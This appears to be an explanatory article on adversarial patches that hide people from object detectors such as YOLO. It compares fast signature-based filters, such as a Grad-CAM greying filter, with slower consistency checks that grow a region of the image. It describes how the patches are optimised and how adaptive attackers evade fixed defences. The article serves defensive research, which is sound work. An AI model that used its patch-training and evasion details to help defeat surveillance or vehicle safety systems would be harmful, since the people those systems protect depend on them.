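# Signature-based and signature-independent defences against adversarial patches: speed, coverage and ways to combine them

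## Adversarial patches and the two ways of catching them

An adversarial patch is a printable pattern optimised to change a machine-learning model's output when it appears in an image. Many patches target object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name their classes. These detectors are used in video surveillance, robotics and autonomous driving. A person holding a suitable patch in front of their body can go undetected by a surveillance system while in full view of the camera.

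Adversarial patches began as attacks on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. Brown and colleagues demonstrated the first trained patch in 2017 (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, 2022). A patch against a classifier works by being more salient than anything else in the picture. The same patch usually fails against a detector because a detector reports on many regions separately, and the attacker has to suppress every box that would otherwise cover the object.

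Some defences look for traits of known patches and tend to be fast. Others test whether the image or the detector's output makes sense. These can catch previously unseen patches but often need seconds per image. The extent of the trade-off between speed and coverage determines what a camera operator can deploy and whether running a fast defence and a slow one together is worthwhile.

### What a detector computes

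Most of the early work on adversarial patches attacked the object detector YOLO. Before YOLO, detection systems ran a classifier over many regions of an image one after another, and one well-known system, R-CNN, took more than 40 seconds per image. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) replaced this with a single pass of one neural network.

The network divides the image into a grid of $S \times S$ cells. The cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts $B$ boxes, and each box consists of five numbers: two for the position of its centre, two for its width and height, and one for the object confidence. The object confidence estimates how likely the box is to contain any object at all, multiplied by how well the box fits. The measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box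 share, divided by the area that they cover together. Each cell also predicts a probability for every class, on the assumption that an object is present. Multiplying the two gives the score of a box for a class:

$$\Pr(\text{Class}_i \mid \text{Object}) \times \Pr(\text{Object}) \times \text{IoU} = \Pr(\text{Class}_i) \times \text{IoU}$$

The original version of YOLO used a 7 × 7 grid, two boxes per cell and 20 classes, which makes 98 boxes per image. The system then drops every box that scores below a threshold. Finally, non-maximum suppression removes overlapping boxes and keeps the most accurate ones. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes YOLO this way.

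Because the score is a product, an attacker can hide an object by lowering either factor. Suppose a box has an object confidence of 0.9 and a person probability of 0.9, for a score of 0.81. If a patch lowers the confidence to 0.2, the score falls to 0.18. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector no longer reports the person, even though the person probability is still 0.9.

### How to make a patch that hides a person

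Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, made the first patch of this kind against people. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in clothing, size and pose. They attacked YOLOv2, which divides an image into cells 32 pixels square and predicts five candidate boxes per cell, each with its own confidence and class scores. An image 416 pixels square therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. The finished patch is about 40 cm square and fits on a piece of cardboard.

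The method treats the pixels of the patch as the quantities to optimise and leaves the detector itself unchanged. It minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The term responsible for hiding objects is $L_{obj}$, the highest object confidence the detector reports in the image. The smaller it is, the less the detector's output indicates that an object is present.

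The other two terms make the patch survive printing and filming. $L_{nps}$, the non-printability score, takes each pixel of the patch, measures the distance from its colour to the nearest colour that a common printer can produce, and adds up the distances:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

Here $P$ is the patch and $C$ the set of printable colours. $L_{tv}$, the total variation, compares each pixel with two of its neighbours, one along each axis:

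$$L_{tv} = \sum_{p \in P} \sqrt{d_1(p)^2 + d_2(p)^2}$$

Here $d_1(p)$ and $d_2(p)$ are the differences in value between the pixel $p$ and those two neighbours. The sum is low for smooth transitions and high for pixel-sized noise, which a camera would blur away. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much printability and smoothness count relative to attack strength. Thys and colleagues chose them by trial.

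Training starts from a patch of random pixels. The detector first draws a box around each person in a collection of photographs. The program then pastes the current patch onto each person, at a fixed position relative to the box, after rotating it by up to 20 degrees, rescaling it, adding noise and varying its brightness and contrast. It runs the detector on the altered images, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation (the standard method for tracing how each input affects a network's output) to work out how to change each pixel of the patch to lower the loss. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, ran this cycle 10,000 times per patch, which took about six hours on their server.

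Thys and colleagues measured how many people the detector still found once a patch was added, taking its output on unpatched pedestrian photographs as 100 per cent. A square of random noise in the same position left 87 per cent, so obstruction alone explains only a small part of the effect. A patch optimised against the person score alone left 78 per cent, one optimised against object confidence alone left 26 per cent, and one optimised against the product of the two left 39 per cent. As a side effect of attacking the person score, one patch optimised against the product came to resemble a teddy bear, which is one of the detector's classes, and the detector tended to report that instead of a person.

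The attack weakens when the patch is off-centre, because training only placed it at the centre of the person. These patches also did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture. To compute the gradients, the attacker needs access to the detector's internals, known as white-box access.

### What the attacker wants, and what the patch looks like

A hiding attack uses a patch to make the detector miss an object. In an appearing attack, the patch looks enough like a normal object that the detector reports one that isn't there, such as a stop sign on an empty roadside. Some patches change the label, so that the detector finds a person but classifies the person as a dog. The attacker's goal affects which defences work, because a test for hidden objects cannot detect an added one.

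Patches also differ in appearance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separates patches made by direct optimisation, as above, from those made by a generative model. Direct optimisation starts from noise and tends to produce garish, irregular patterns. A generative model produces natural-looking images, so a patch can pass for a picture of a dog or a cartoon print on a shirt. Natural-looking patches have usually been weaker attacks. Sharma and colleagues describe a trade-off between how easily people notice a patch and how well it works, though they also report work by Liu and colleagues that aimed to make patches both less noticeable and more effective by exploiting the regions to which a network is most sensitive. Natural-looking patches may evade defences that search for rough texture.

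### Where the idea of a signature comes from

The word "signature" comes from virus scanning. Early computer viruses copied themselves unchanged from program to program. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) explains that an analyst would study each new virus and pick out a sequence of bytes that occurred in every infection and in no other program. That sequence was the virus's signature, and the first antivirus programs did little more than search files for known signatures.

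Virus writers responded by encrypting the body of the virus with a new key at each infection. Only the short decryption routine stayed constant, so scanners began searching for that instead. Polymorphic viruses then generated a new decryption routine each time, some with billions of billions of billions of possible variants, so a fixed signature no longer worked. Antivirus companies began running each suspect program inside a simulated computer until the virus decrypted itself, and then identified it with an ordinary signature search. This caught far more viruses but took longer. Nachenberg estimates that simulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses but be too slow for the average user, while simulating only the first 15 instructions would miss some. Antivirus software therefore faced the conflict between speed and coverage long before adversarial patches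 existed.

In network security, a signature-based intrusion detection system compares traffic with patterns of known attacks and treats everything else as normal. The field also developed an alternative, the anomaly-based system, which models normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. This system can detect new attacks, but it also raises alarms over unfamiliar, harmless activity.

The same distinction applies to patch defences. Liang and colleagues introduced the terms "signature-based" and "signature-independent" for two methods of their own. A signature-based defence recognises patches by a signature, which is a measurable trait that known patches share and clean images mostly lack. The trait can be found by hand or learned from examples. A signature-independent defence tests for a property that clean inputs should have, without using examples or traits of known attacks. One such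 property is content consistency, the expectation that an object detected in part of an image is still detected when more of the image is shown.

In practice, defences lie on a spectrum between these two types. At one end, a defence could store a single known patch and search for copies of it. A model trained on a dataset of patches generalises further, at least to patches that resemble its examples. How far it generalises depends partly on the data. Zheng and colleagues built a set of 94 patches applied to 94,000 images, while two earlier sets had 60 patches in 1,011 images and 25 patches in 9,266 images. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) still describes the shortage of patch datasets as a significant obstacle to defences. A defence called LGS needs no example patches, only the assumption that pixel values vary more sharply inside a patch than in a clean image. This assumption is still a signature,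 though a very broad one, because it came from looking at patches. At the other end are defences built from clean images alone, which flag whatever does not fit.

Signatures in virus scanners varied in the same way. In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *signature* both as a pattern associated with an attack, such as a string of bits in a virus, and as a set of characteristics that can identify known malware and "some new variants".

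Because of this gradation, a defence's label does not show which attacks are unknown to it. An attack is unknown to a defence if its patches were not used to design, train or tune that defence. A patch used to choose a clean-image method's alarm threshold, for example, is no longer unknown to that method.

### Alarms, repairs and how to score them

Some defences only raise an alarm when they detect a patch, leaving the response to a guard or another program. Others remove the patch to restore the detection, usually by locating the suspicious region, painting over it or filling it with plausible content, and rerunning the detector. Repair suits a vehicle that must brake for a pedestrian, since an alarm alone does not show where the pedestrian is. However, a mistaken repair can erase part of a real object from a clean image.

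The usual score for repairs is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. With a lower score threshold, the detector finds more objects but usually also produces more false boxes. Varying the threshold traces a curve of precision against recall, which AP summarises as one number from 0 to 100. In the common variant AP@0.5, a box is correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Comparing AP on attacked images with and without the defence shows how much of the damage the defence undoes, and the same comparison on clean images shows how much harm it does. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, which for a hiding attack means the detector misses the object.

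For alarms, the detection rate should be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of clean images that a defence flags as attacked. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 2,592,000 frames a day, so even a 1 per cent false alarm rate means nearly 26,000 false alarms daily if every flagged frame counts. Small test sets cannot rule out such rates. A defence with an actual false alarm rate of 3 per cent would raise no alarms on 100 independent clean images about one time in twenty.

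### The time budget of a camera

Latency is the time from the arrival of an image to the verdict on it. Throughput is the number of images processed per second. Extra hardware can raise throughput without shortening latency. If a check takes 1.5 seconds, 45 copies of it running in parallel can keep up with a camera at 30 frames per second, but each verdict still comes 1.5 seconds after its image arrives, and in that time a person on foot moves about two metres.

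Redmon and colleagues take 30 frames per second as the minimum for "real-time", which means a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. Their own detector ran at 45 frames per second on a 2015 graphics card, or about 22 milliseconds per frame. A defence that ran after the detector on the same card would have had 11 milliseconds left. Newer hardware leaves more time, but some defences are inherently slow because they run the detector many times per image. A check that ran this detector 20 times on different parts of an image would need about 440 milliseconds, during which 13 more frames would arrive.

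### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If a defence flags patches by some measurable trait, the attacker can simply add a term to the patch loss that penalises the trait, then optimise for a patch that hides the person without it. These two aims may conflict, leaving the attacker with a weaker patch or none, and a good defence forces this conflict.

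Adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, are easily confused with unknown attacks, which the defence has not encountered before. A naturalistic patch made by someone who has never heard of the defence may be unknown to it without being adaptive. Polymorphic viruses were adaptive because virus writers designed them to defeat signature scanning. Good results on unfamiliar patches therefore don't show that a defence can pass the harder test of an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

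## A filter built on one trait of known patches

In 2021 Liang and colleagues, at Renmin University of China, found a measurable trait in patches made with the method of Thys and colleagues. They used it to build a filter that runs before an unmodified detector. The filter scores every pixel for the trait, paints the highest-scoring ones grey, and passes the altered image to the detector, which can then usually find the person again.

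By the researchers' measure, the patch pixels counted in favour of a person being in the picture, often more strongly than the person's own body did. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the patch is meant to hide the person.

### Scoring pixels with Grad-CAM

The measure is Grad-CAM, a technique that shows which parts of an image contributed to a particular output of a neural network. Each layer of a network like YOLO produces a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge or a texture, occurs in each part of the image. Grad-CAM works out how much each map matters to the output and combines the maps into a single heat map.

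Liang and colleagues apply it to the probability of the class Person. The first step takes the gradient of that probability with respect to the feature maps of the output layer:

$$g_k^p = \frac{\partial P_{Person}}{\partial F^k}$$

Here $F^k$ is the $k$-th feature map. A positive gradient at some position means that a stronger response there would make the detector more confident that it has found a person. The second step averages the gradient over the whole map, which is $H$ cells high and $W$ cells wide, to get one weight per map:

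$$\alpha_k^p = \frac{1}{H \cdot W} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{W} g_k^p(i,j)$$

The third step multiplies each map by its weight, adds up the results, and replaces negative totals with zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

$$L^p = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^p F^k\right)$$

In a network with only two feature maps, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a position where the maps have the values 4 and 1 gets a score of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Where the values are 0.5 and 3, the sum is −0.35, and the score is 0 because negative sums are set to 0. The heat map therefore shows only evidence for a person.

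Finally, the program enlarges the heat map to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values, so every pixel has a score. In YOLOv2 the heat map starts with only one value per grid cell, so its hot areas have soft edges and cannot follow a patch's outline exactly.

Grad-CAM was originally a tool for classifiers, which give one answer per image, whereas a detector may report a dozen objects. *Object Hider* (2020) therefore adapts it to work from the confidence of individual boxes. The paper's attack then places the patch in the regions that Grad-CAM highlights.

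### Why patch pixels score high

In Liang and colleagues' heat maps, the patch contained most of the hottest points, whether they pasted it into an image digitally or photographed a printed one. The same was true of a patch made to hide a dog, which scored high for the class Dog.

Their explanation starts from the way the patch comes about. Training changes each pixel in whichever direction lowers the object confidence. Write $c$ for that confidence, $s$ for the Grad-CAM score and $v$ for the value of one pixel. Leaving aside the terms for printability and smoothness, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the pixel by $-\eta \, \partial c / \partial v$, and the score then changes by roughly

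$$\Delta s \approx -\eta \, \frac{\partial s}{\partial v} \, \frac{\partial c}{\partial v}$$

If the two gradients have opposite signs, this is positive, and the step that lowers the confidence also raises the score. Liang and colleagues found opposite signs at 50.3 per cent of patch pixels and 7.93 per cent of normal pixels.

These figures support the explanation less firmly than they might seem to, because two unrelated gradients would also point in opposite directions about half the time. The figure for normal pixels is more striking. Confidence and person score nearly always rise and fall together there, as expected of a working detector, but in a patch that link disappears. Whether the scores then rise overall depends on the sizes of the gradients as well as their signs, so the direct evidence that they do comes from the heat maps.

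The detector's score is the object confidence multiplied by the class probability, which helps explain this. An attacker who drives the object confidence close to zero can ignore the class, and nothing in the training method of Thys and colleagues suppresses the evidence for a person. A patch trained to lower the person probability would probably lack the trait, but in their tests such patches hid far fewer people.

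The trait may therefore not carry over to every detector. Feng, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fight Fire with Fire*, a later paper from the same university group, that the newer YOLOv8 has no object confidence and uses the class score alone. An attack on YOLOv8 has to lower the class score itself, so the mismatch between confidence and class evidence cannot arise in the same way.

Liang and colleagues also speculate that such a patch may introduce phantom people in front of the real one. On this explanation, the detector misses the real person because its training photographs contained no people inside people. They consider a full theoretical account very difficult, but the filter doesn't need one because it relies on the high scores, whatever causes them.

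### From heat map to filter

The filter first runs the detector on the incoming image and computes the Grad-CAM scores for the class Person. It then paints the $n$ per cent of pixels with the highest scores mid-grey (red, green and blue all at 128 on a scale from 0 to 255) and runs the detector again on the result. Grey worked better than black or white in the experiments. The filter doesn't change the detector's weights, so an operator can add it to a system already in use.

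If $n$ is too small, enough of the patch remains to hide the person, and if it is too large, the grey covers too much of the person for the detector to find them. Liang and colleagues show an example with $n$ from 5 to 45, in which the detector misses the person when $n$ is below 10 or above 30. They got the best results on a few dozen images with $n$ between 15 and 25, and used 15 for their test.

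Patches take up different amounts of the picture, so a fixed share can be too large or too small. In an image 416 pixels square, 15 per cent is about 26,000 pixels. If the person is at a distance and the patch measures 60 × 60 pixels, it covers only 3,600, and the filter greys out about seven times as much as it needs to. Much of the excess is probably on the person, whose pixels also score high for the class Person. If the person stands so close that the patch fills a quarter of the frame, the filter leaves at least two fifths of the patch in place. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter removes some harmless pixels but consider this tolerable because YOLO can recognise a person from a very small visible part.

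The filter also greys out 15 per cent of every clean image, because it has no step that checks whether an attack is under way. *Saliuitl Ensemble Salience Guided Recovery of Adversarial Patches against CNNs* (2025) objects that repair defences in general run the full repair on every input, although most inputs contain no patch.

Later filters let the image itself determine how much to remove. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) also uses gradients to find suspicious pixels and covers them with a neutral colour, but its gradients show which pixels contribute most to an inconsistency over time. The method adds up the gradients in windows of 20 × 20 pixels, moved five pixels at a time, and masks only windows whose total exceeds

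$$n = \tilde{x} + \lambda Q$$

Here $n$ is now a threshold rather than a percentage, $\tilde{x}$ is the median of the totals in that image, $Q$ is their interquartile range (the spread of the middle half), and $\lambda$ is a constant set by experiment. With a median of 10, an interquartile range of 4 and $\lambda = 3$, the filter would mask windows with totals above 22. A clean image should have no windows with totals so far above the rest, so it should lose little or nothing.

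Jedi, a defence that *SpaNN* (2025) uses for comparison, also looks for a single trait that people identified by hand, but it uses high entropy instead of the Grad-CAM filter's trait. Entropy here means how varied and unpredictable the pixel values are. Jedi slides a window over the image, measures the entropy inside it, and keeps the regions above a threshold that depends partly on the image and partly on statistics collected from clean images.

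### The test on 100 images

Liang and colleagues tested their filter on 50 patched and 50 clean images. The set is small because making the patches took hundreds of hours. YOLO found the person in all 50 clean images both with and without the filter. The filter raised the number of patched images in which YOLO found the person from 0 to 46.

This effect is large and would be hard to attribute to chance, but the exact rates are much less certain. A result of 46 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 81 to 97 per cent. Even with no losses in 50 clean images, the filter could still make the detector miss a person in up to 6 per cent of clean images.

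The test also used a known attack. The signature came from studying patches made by the method of Thys and colleagues, and the test checked whether the filter could undo patches made the same way, although the individual patches could be new to it.

### Eighty-five milliseconds and the frame budget

Filtering takes about 85 milliseconds per image, an overhead that Liang and colleagues call acceptable and that is very small compared with a check that takes seconds. The filter is fast because it needs only one heat map per image and does not have to test the many places where a patch might be.

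The filter is still too slow to run on every frame of an ordinary video at 30 frames per second. One copy can process just under 12 images per second, and the detector still has to run on each filtered image. With the original YOLO, which needed 22 milliseconds, filtering and detection together would take 107 milliseconds, or about nine images per second. Three copies of the filter running in parallel could keep up with the camera, but they would not shorten the delay for each image.

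How much an 85-millisecond delay matters depends on the use. A person on foot moves about 12 centimetres in that time, which makes no difference to a surveillance camera. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.2 metres, in addition to the distance it covers during its other delays before braking. Feng and colleagues regard about ten frames per second as acceptable for detecting patch attacks in practice, and the filter is roughly fast enough by that standard. They also note that surveillance systems do not need to check every frame.

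In their own measurements, on a single RTX 3090 graphics card with YOLOv2 as the detector, LGS, the defence that assumes pixel values vary sharply inside a patch, took 40 to 55 milliseconds per image. ObjectSeeker, a signature-independent defence that crops the image into many parts, took 3.6 to 4 seconds. The Grad-CAM filter's 85 milliseconds were measured on different hardware, so the comparison is not exact, but the filter is clearly at the fast end.

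### Patches without the trait

Liang and colleagues then attacked their own filter with patches made to suppress the high Grad-CAM scores while still hiding the person. The filter missed 28 of 50 such patches, compared with 4 of 50 ordinary ones.

A fixed trait is open to this kind of attack when the patch does not need it in order to work. The patch hides a person by lowering the object confidence, and the high person scores are a by-product of one way of doing that. A patch has many thousands of pixels, and a great many arrangements of them will hide a person. The original training method did not favour arrangements with low Grad-CAM scores, so the patches it produced shared the trait. An attacker who knows about the filter has a reason to look for arrangements with low scores. The attacker can also calculate those scores exactly, because Grad-CAM is a published formula and the filter applies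 it to the same detector the patch targets.

The trait did hinder the attacker, since 22 of the 50 altered patches failed. But this helps a defender only a little, because an attacker with a copy of the detector and the filter can test patches in private and print only one that works.

Feng and colleagues provide evidence that defences are vulnerable largely because they are fixed. Their defence adds a small picture to the image, such as a giraffe, called a canary. They train the canary so that the detector recognises it in a clean image but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby, and a missing canary raises the alarm. With one canary always in the same place, patches adapted to the defence escaped detection in 338 of 488 images. When the program chose at random among three canaries and two positions, none of the adapted patches escaped, although making them took more than 37 days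 of computing. They also attacked another group's earlier defence, which surrounds the image with a fixed trained frame, and evaded it in 357 of the 488 images.

When the designers of a defence fail to break it, someone else may still find a better attack. Still, the contrast between the fixed and random versions of the same canary defence is striking, and the Grad-CAM filter is entirely fixed, so the same image always produces the same grey areas.

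Patches can also lack a trait without anyone trying to remove it. Feng and colleagues tested LGS on photographs of people holding printed patches, with YOLOv2 as the detector. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. LGS scored 0.84 on the patches of Thys and colleagues but only 0.18 on natural-looking ones, which Feng and colleagues attribute to such patches not resembling noise. When patches were pasted in digitally, the scores were 0.59 and 0.67, so a natural appearance does not always defeat LGS. Still, the drop in the photographs shows that a filter built on a broad, hand-picked trait can fail badly on a patch that nobody designed to evade it.

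### One signature in 2021, two in 2025

Liang and colleagues propose to keep finding new signatures as attackers shed the old ones, as antivirus companies did. The first version of their paper, released in June 2021, used a single signature. Li, Feng, Huang and Liang published a revised version in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in 2025, and in its abstract they describe two signatures and real-time detection. The 50.3 per cent, the four missed people, the 85 milliseconds and the 28 successful evasions all come from the 2021 version.

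Each trait added to a filter of this type takes time to compute and can remove more of the image. Two filters that each grey out a different 15 per cent of the image would together remove 30 per cent, which is about where the detector began to miss the person in the 2021 example. Someone also has to discover a trait before a filter can use it, so the first patches without any known trait will get through. For those patches, Liang and colleagues developed a slower method that checks content consistency instead of looking for a trait.

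## Checking whether an object vanishes as the view widens

A patch can affect a detector only if it is in the image the detector receives. If a person holds a patch at the waist and someone crops the photograph to the head and shoulders, the detector will usually find the person. Once the crop is wide enough to include the patch, the person disappears from the output. Liang and colleagues based their signature-independent method on this disappearance. It gives the detector a small part of the image, widens the view step by step, and raises an alarm if a detected person vanishes.

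This test relies only on content consistency, meaning that a detector should not stop detecting a person when more of them is visible. It does not use a patch's colours or Grad-CAM scores.

### A rule about transitions

Suppose the method examines regions $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_n$, each containing the one before. Let $d(R_t)$ be 1 if the detector finds the person in region $R_t$ and 0 if it does not. Content consistency then requires, at every step,

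$$d(R_t) \leq d(R_{t+1})$$

The only forbidden transition is from 1 (detected) to 0 (not detected). A clean image might give 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, because the smallest regions show too little of the person. An attacked image might give 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The sequence 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 contains no such transition, so it raises no alarm. This is correct for an empty street, but it also means that the check misses a patch that works on every region.

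A successful hiding attack makes the detector miss the person in the full image, so the sequence must end in 0 if the region grows that far. If any earlier region gave a 1, the value must have dropped at some point. The defender therefore does not need to know the patch's location or shape. One region that shows the person well enough for detection is sufficient, provided the region keeps growing from there.

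### How the region grows

Testing every possible region would take too long. The method divides the image into 19 × 19 blocks, which contain 36,100 different rectangles. The original YOLO takes 22 milliseconds to process each one, so a complete search would take 13 minutes. Liang and colleagues instead grow a region from a small starting area, called a seed, and choose the direction of growth using a measure that is quick to compute.

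Until the detector finds a person, the region grows according to the class probability for Person, so that it takes in enough of the body for the detector to recognise. Class probability is a reasonable guide even in an attacked image, because the usual patch attacks only the object confidence. However, patch pixels also have high person scores, so the choice of seed matters. A region that starts on the patch contains the disturbance from the beginning and may never produce the detection that the rule needs.

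After a detection, the aim is to find whatever might make the person vanish, and the method switches to two-dimensional entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} \sum_{j=0}^{255} p_{ij} \log_2 p_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the grey value of a pixel, $j$ is the average grey value of the pixels around it, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of pixels in the region that have this pair of values. A uniform area has an entropy of zero. Ordinary entropy depends only on how often each shade occurs, so a region that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit whether the black fills one side or is scattered at random. Two-dimensional entropy is about 1 bit for the solid halves but about 3.5 bits for the random scatter, if each pixel has eight neighbours. Directly optimised patches tend to be garish and irregular, so growing the region towards higher entropy usually reaches them quickly.

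The algorithm applies a 5 per cent threshold to the gain from growing the region, so that negligible differences do not influence how it grows. It stops and raises an alarm as soon as a detected person disappears. If growth ends without a disappearance, the image passes.

In a picture of several people, a region that grows from a hidden person may take in an unpatched neighbour, and the detector will then still report a person after the hidden one has vanished. The check therefore has to follow each person separately, which takes longer the more people there are.

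### One image, step by step

In this example, a person with a patch at the waist stands in front of a plain wall. The detector reports a person when the score is at least 0.4. The table uses invented numbers to show how the check might proceed.

| Region shown to the detector | Score for Person | State | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the face | 0.15 | not detected | grow downwards, guided by class probability |
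| Head and shoulders | 0.62 | detected | grow downwards, guided by entropy |
| Head, chest and top edge of the patch | 0.47 | detected | grow downwards again |
| Head, chest and most of the patch | 0.09 | not detected | raise the alarm |

When the region shows the head and shoulders, its entropy is 6.0 bits. Adding wall on the left would raise this to 6.1 and adding wall on the right to 6.2, both gains of less than 4 per cent. Adding the blocks below, which contain the top of the patch, raises it to 6.9, a gain of 15 per cent, so the region grows downwards. Without the patch, the new blocks would have shown more of the person's clothes, and the score should have stayed above 0.4.

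The alarm also gives a rough location, because the last blocks added before the person vanished probably contain part of the patch.

### Why the check takes a second and a half

Liang and colleagues measured an average of 1.52 seconds per image for this method, about 18 times as long as their Grad-CAM filter takes. The method is slow because it runs the detector on one region after another. A rectangle that starts as a single block and gains one row or column at a time needs 36 steps to fill the grid. At 22 milliseconds per run, those steps take about 0.8 seconds, not counting any extra runs to compare directions or follow a second person.

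The steps must also run in sequence, because the program needs the detector's result for the current region before it can decide where to grow next. Additional hardware therefore does little to reduce latency. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 21 metres in 1.52 seconds, so the method is too slow to be the only protection for emergency braking, but a guard watching a building entrance can usually wait that long. A faster detector would shorten every step, so the 1.52 seconds depends on the 2021 equipment as well as the method.

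Liang and colleagues considered and rejected a method that needs less computation, which was to count the faces in the image and compare the total with the number of people that the object detector reports. More faces than people would suggest that someone is hiding. A face count fails when the person turns away from the camera or wears a mask, and it cannot protect a car detector. Region growing needs only the object detector, so it can in principle check any class that the detector recognises.

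### The 2021 results

The method caught 48 of 50 images with original patches and 47 of 50 with the patches altered to evade the Grad-CAM filter. It raised no false alarms on 100 clean images.

The 48 catches are no real improvement on the filter, which recovered 46 people in its own test of 50 original patches. The two methods differed much more on the altered patches, where the filter failed on 28 of the 50 and region growing on only three. This would be expected, since region growing ignores the trait the attacker removed. However, the altered patches were designed to evade only the filter. The result is therefore evidence that region growing covers a new kind of patch, but little evidence of how it would perform against attackers who know about it.

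A test with adversarial T-shirts provides better evidence on unknown attacks. A pattern on a shirt bends and folds as the wearer moves, unlike a patch on cardboard. Liang and colleagues ran the method on 20 images of such shirts without retuning it, and it detected the attack in all 20. With so few images, the true detection rate could be as low as about 84 per cent. If several of the images show the same shirt, the test also covers fewer than 20 independent attacks.

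Liang and colleagues also give examples with Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, and with camouflage, an adversarial pattern spread over an object's surface. These examples suggest that the method does not depend on YOLO or a rectangular patch, but they are too few to establish a detection rate.

### When clean objects vanish

Clean images can also break the rule. A detector may label a coat on a hook as a person in a narrow crop, then correctly drop the label when a wider view shows the hook and the wall. This would trigger a false alarm. Scale can cause a similar problem. If a program enlarges each region to the detector's input size, a distant person may be large enough to detect in a crop but too small to detect in the full frame. The detector then misses a real person even though there was no attack.

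Scores near the threshold are also likely to cause false alarms. If a person's score drops from 0.41 to 0.39 as the background changes, the result changes from "detected" to "not detected". Requiring a larger drop, say from above 0.6 to below 0.3, would avoid many of these alarms, but it would also miss attacks that hide a person whom the detector only barely finds in the narrow view.

The 2021 work tests this assumption only on the 100 clean images, which are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 3 per cent. One copy of the method running continuously could check almost 57,000 frames a day, so that rate would mean about 1,700 false alarms daily. Even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 57 a day. The images may also include few people whom the detector can only just find, and those are the cases where the rule is most likely to fail.

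### Large patches and smooth patches

The method needs a region that shows enough of the person and not too much of the patch. A patch 40 cm square leaves the head, shoulders and legs uncovered. A full-length coat with an adversarial pattern might leave only the face and hands uncovered, and if the detector cannot recognise a person from those, the sequence stays at 0 and the method raises no alarm. The T-shirt result is encouraging because a shirt covers much of the torso, but it still leaves the head and legs in view.

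Attacks that cover more of the body already exist. *PBCAT* (2025) proposes a way of training detectors to resist physical attacks that use adversarial textures as well as ordinary patches. The method improved detection accuracy by 29.7 per cent over earlier defences against one adversarial texture. A retrained detector relies less on an uncovered part of the body because it learns to find the person despite the pattern.

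High entropy is a trait of many known patches, and the filter Jedi uses it as a signature. Region growing also uses entropy, but can still be called signature-independent because entropy only influences where the method looks next. The alarm depends on whether the person vanishes, so a colourful but harmless poster can draw the region towards it without triggering an alarm.

The direction in which the region grows can still affect coverage. A smooth, natural-looking patch adds little entropy, so the region may grow into a busy hedge or a crowd before it reaches the patch. The method still catches the attack if growth continues to the edges of the image, though it takes longer, but it misses the attack if growth stops early because the entropy gains are small. The final test therefore does not depend on signatures, but the search that leads to it relies on an assumption about what patches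 look like.

### Would an adaptive attack be "almost impossible"?

In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Liang and colleagues write that the signature-independent method makes defence-aware attacks "almost impossible" to perform. The argument for this is strong. When the detector examines a crop without the patch, the patch's pixels don't enter the calculation, so no amount of optimising the patch can change the detector's answer for that crop. The Grad-CAM filter, by contrast, bases its decision about the patch entirely on pixels the attacker controls.

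The attacker can still try to stop the method from examining such a crop. A larger pattern reduces the number of useful crops, and a hood or an umbrella can hide the head without any optimisation. A patch with high class probability might make the region grow towards it early, so that the region includes the patch before the detector has found the person. A patch with low entropy might keep the region from growing towards it after a detection. These attacks interfere with the search but do not undermine the principle of content consistency.

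The growth procedure makes optimisation harder because its choice of direction changes abruptly, so the attacker cannot follow a gradient through the whole process as in ordinary patch training. But an attacker can generate many candidate patches, run the complete defence on each, and keep those that come closest to evading it. At 1.52 seconds per image, testing 10,000 candidates on one image each would take just over four hours on one machine. A patch that has to work from many angles and distances would need far more tests.

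The defence caught 47 of 50 altered patches, but this does not test the claim because those patches targeted another defence. A convincing test would give the attacker the seed rule, the thresholds and plenty of computing time, and allow patterns of different sizes. Without such a test, "very difficult with a small patch" is easier to defend than "almost impossible". The history of PercepGuard, a related defence, is another reason for caution.

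### Checks over time and context

PercepGuard compares what an object looks like with how it moves. Man, Muller and colleagues designed it in *That Person Moves Like A Car* for vehicles that might brake on a motorway because their detector mistook the car ahead for a person. A tracking program links the boxes around an object from frame to frame. A small neural network then predicts the object's class from the sequence of box positions, heights and widths. If the network predicts "car" and the detector predicts "person", PercepGuard raises an alarm. The network trains on clean driving videos and needs no examples of patches.

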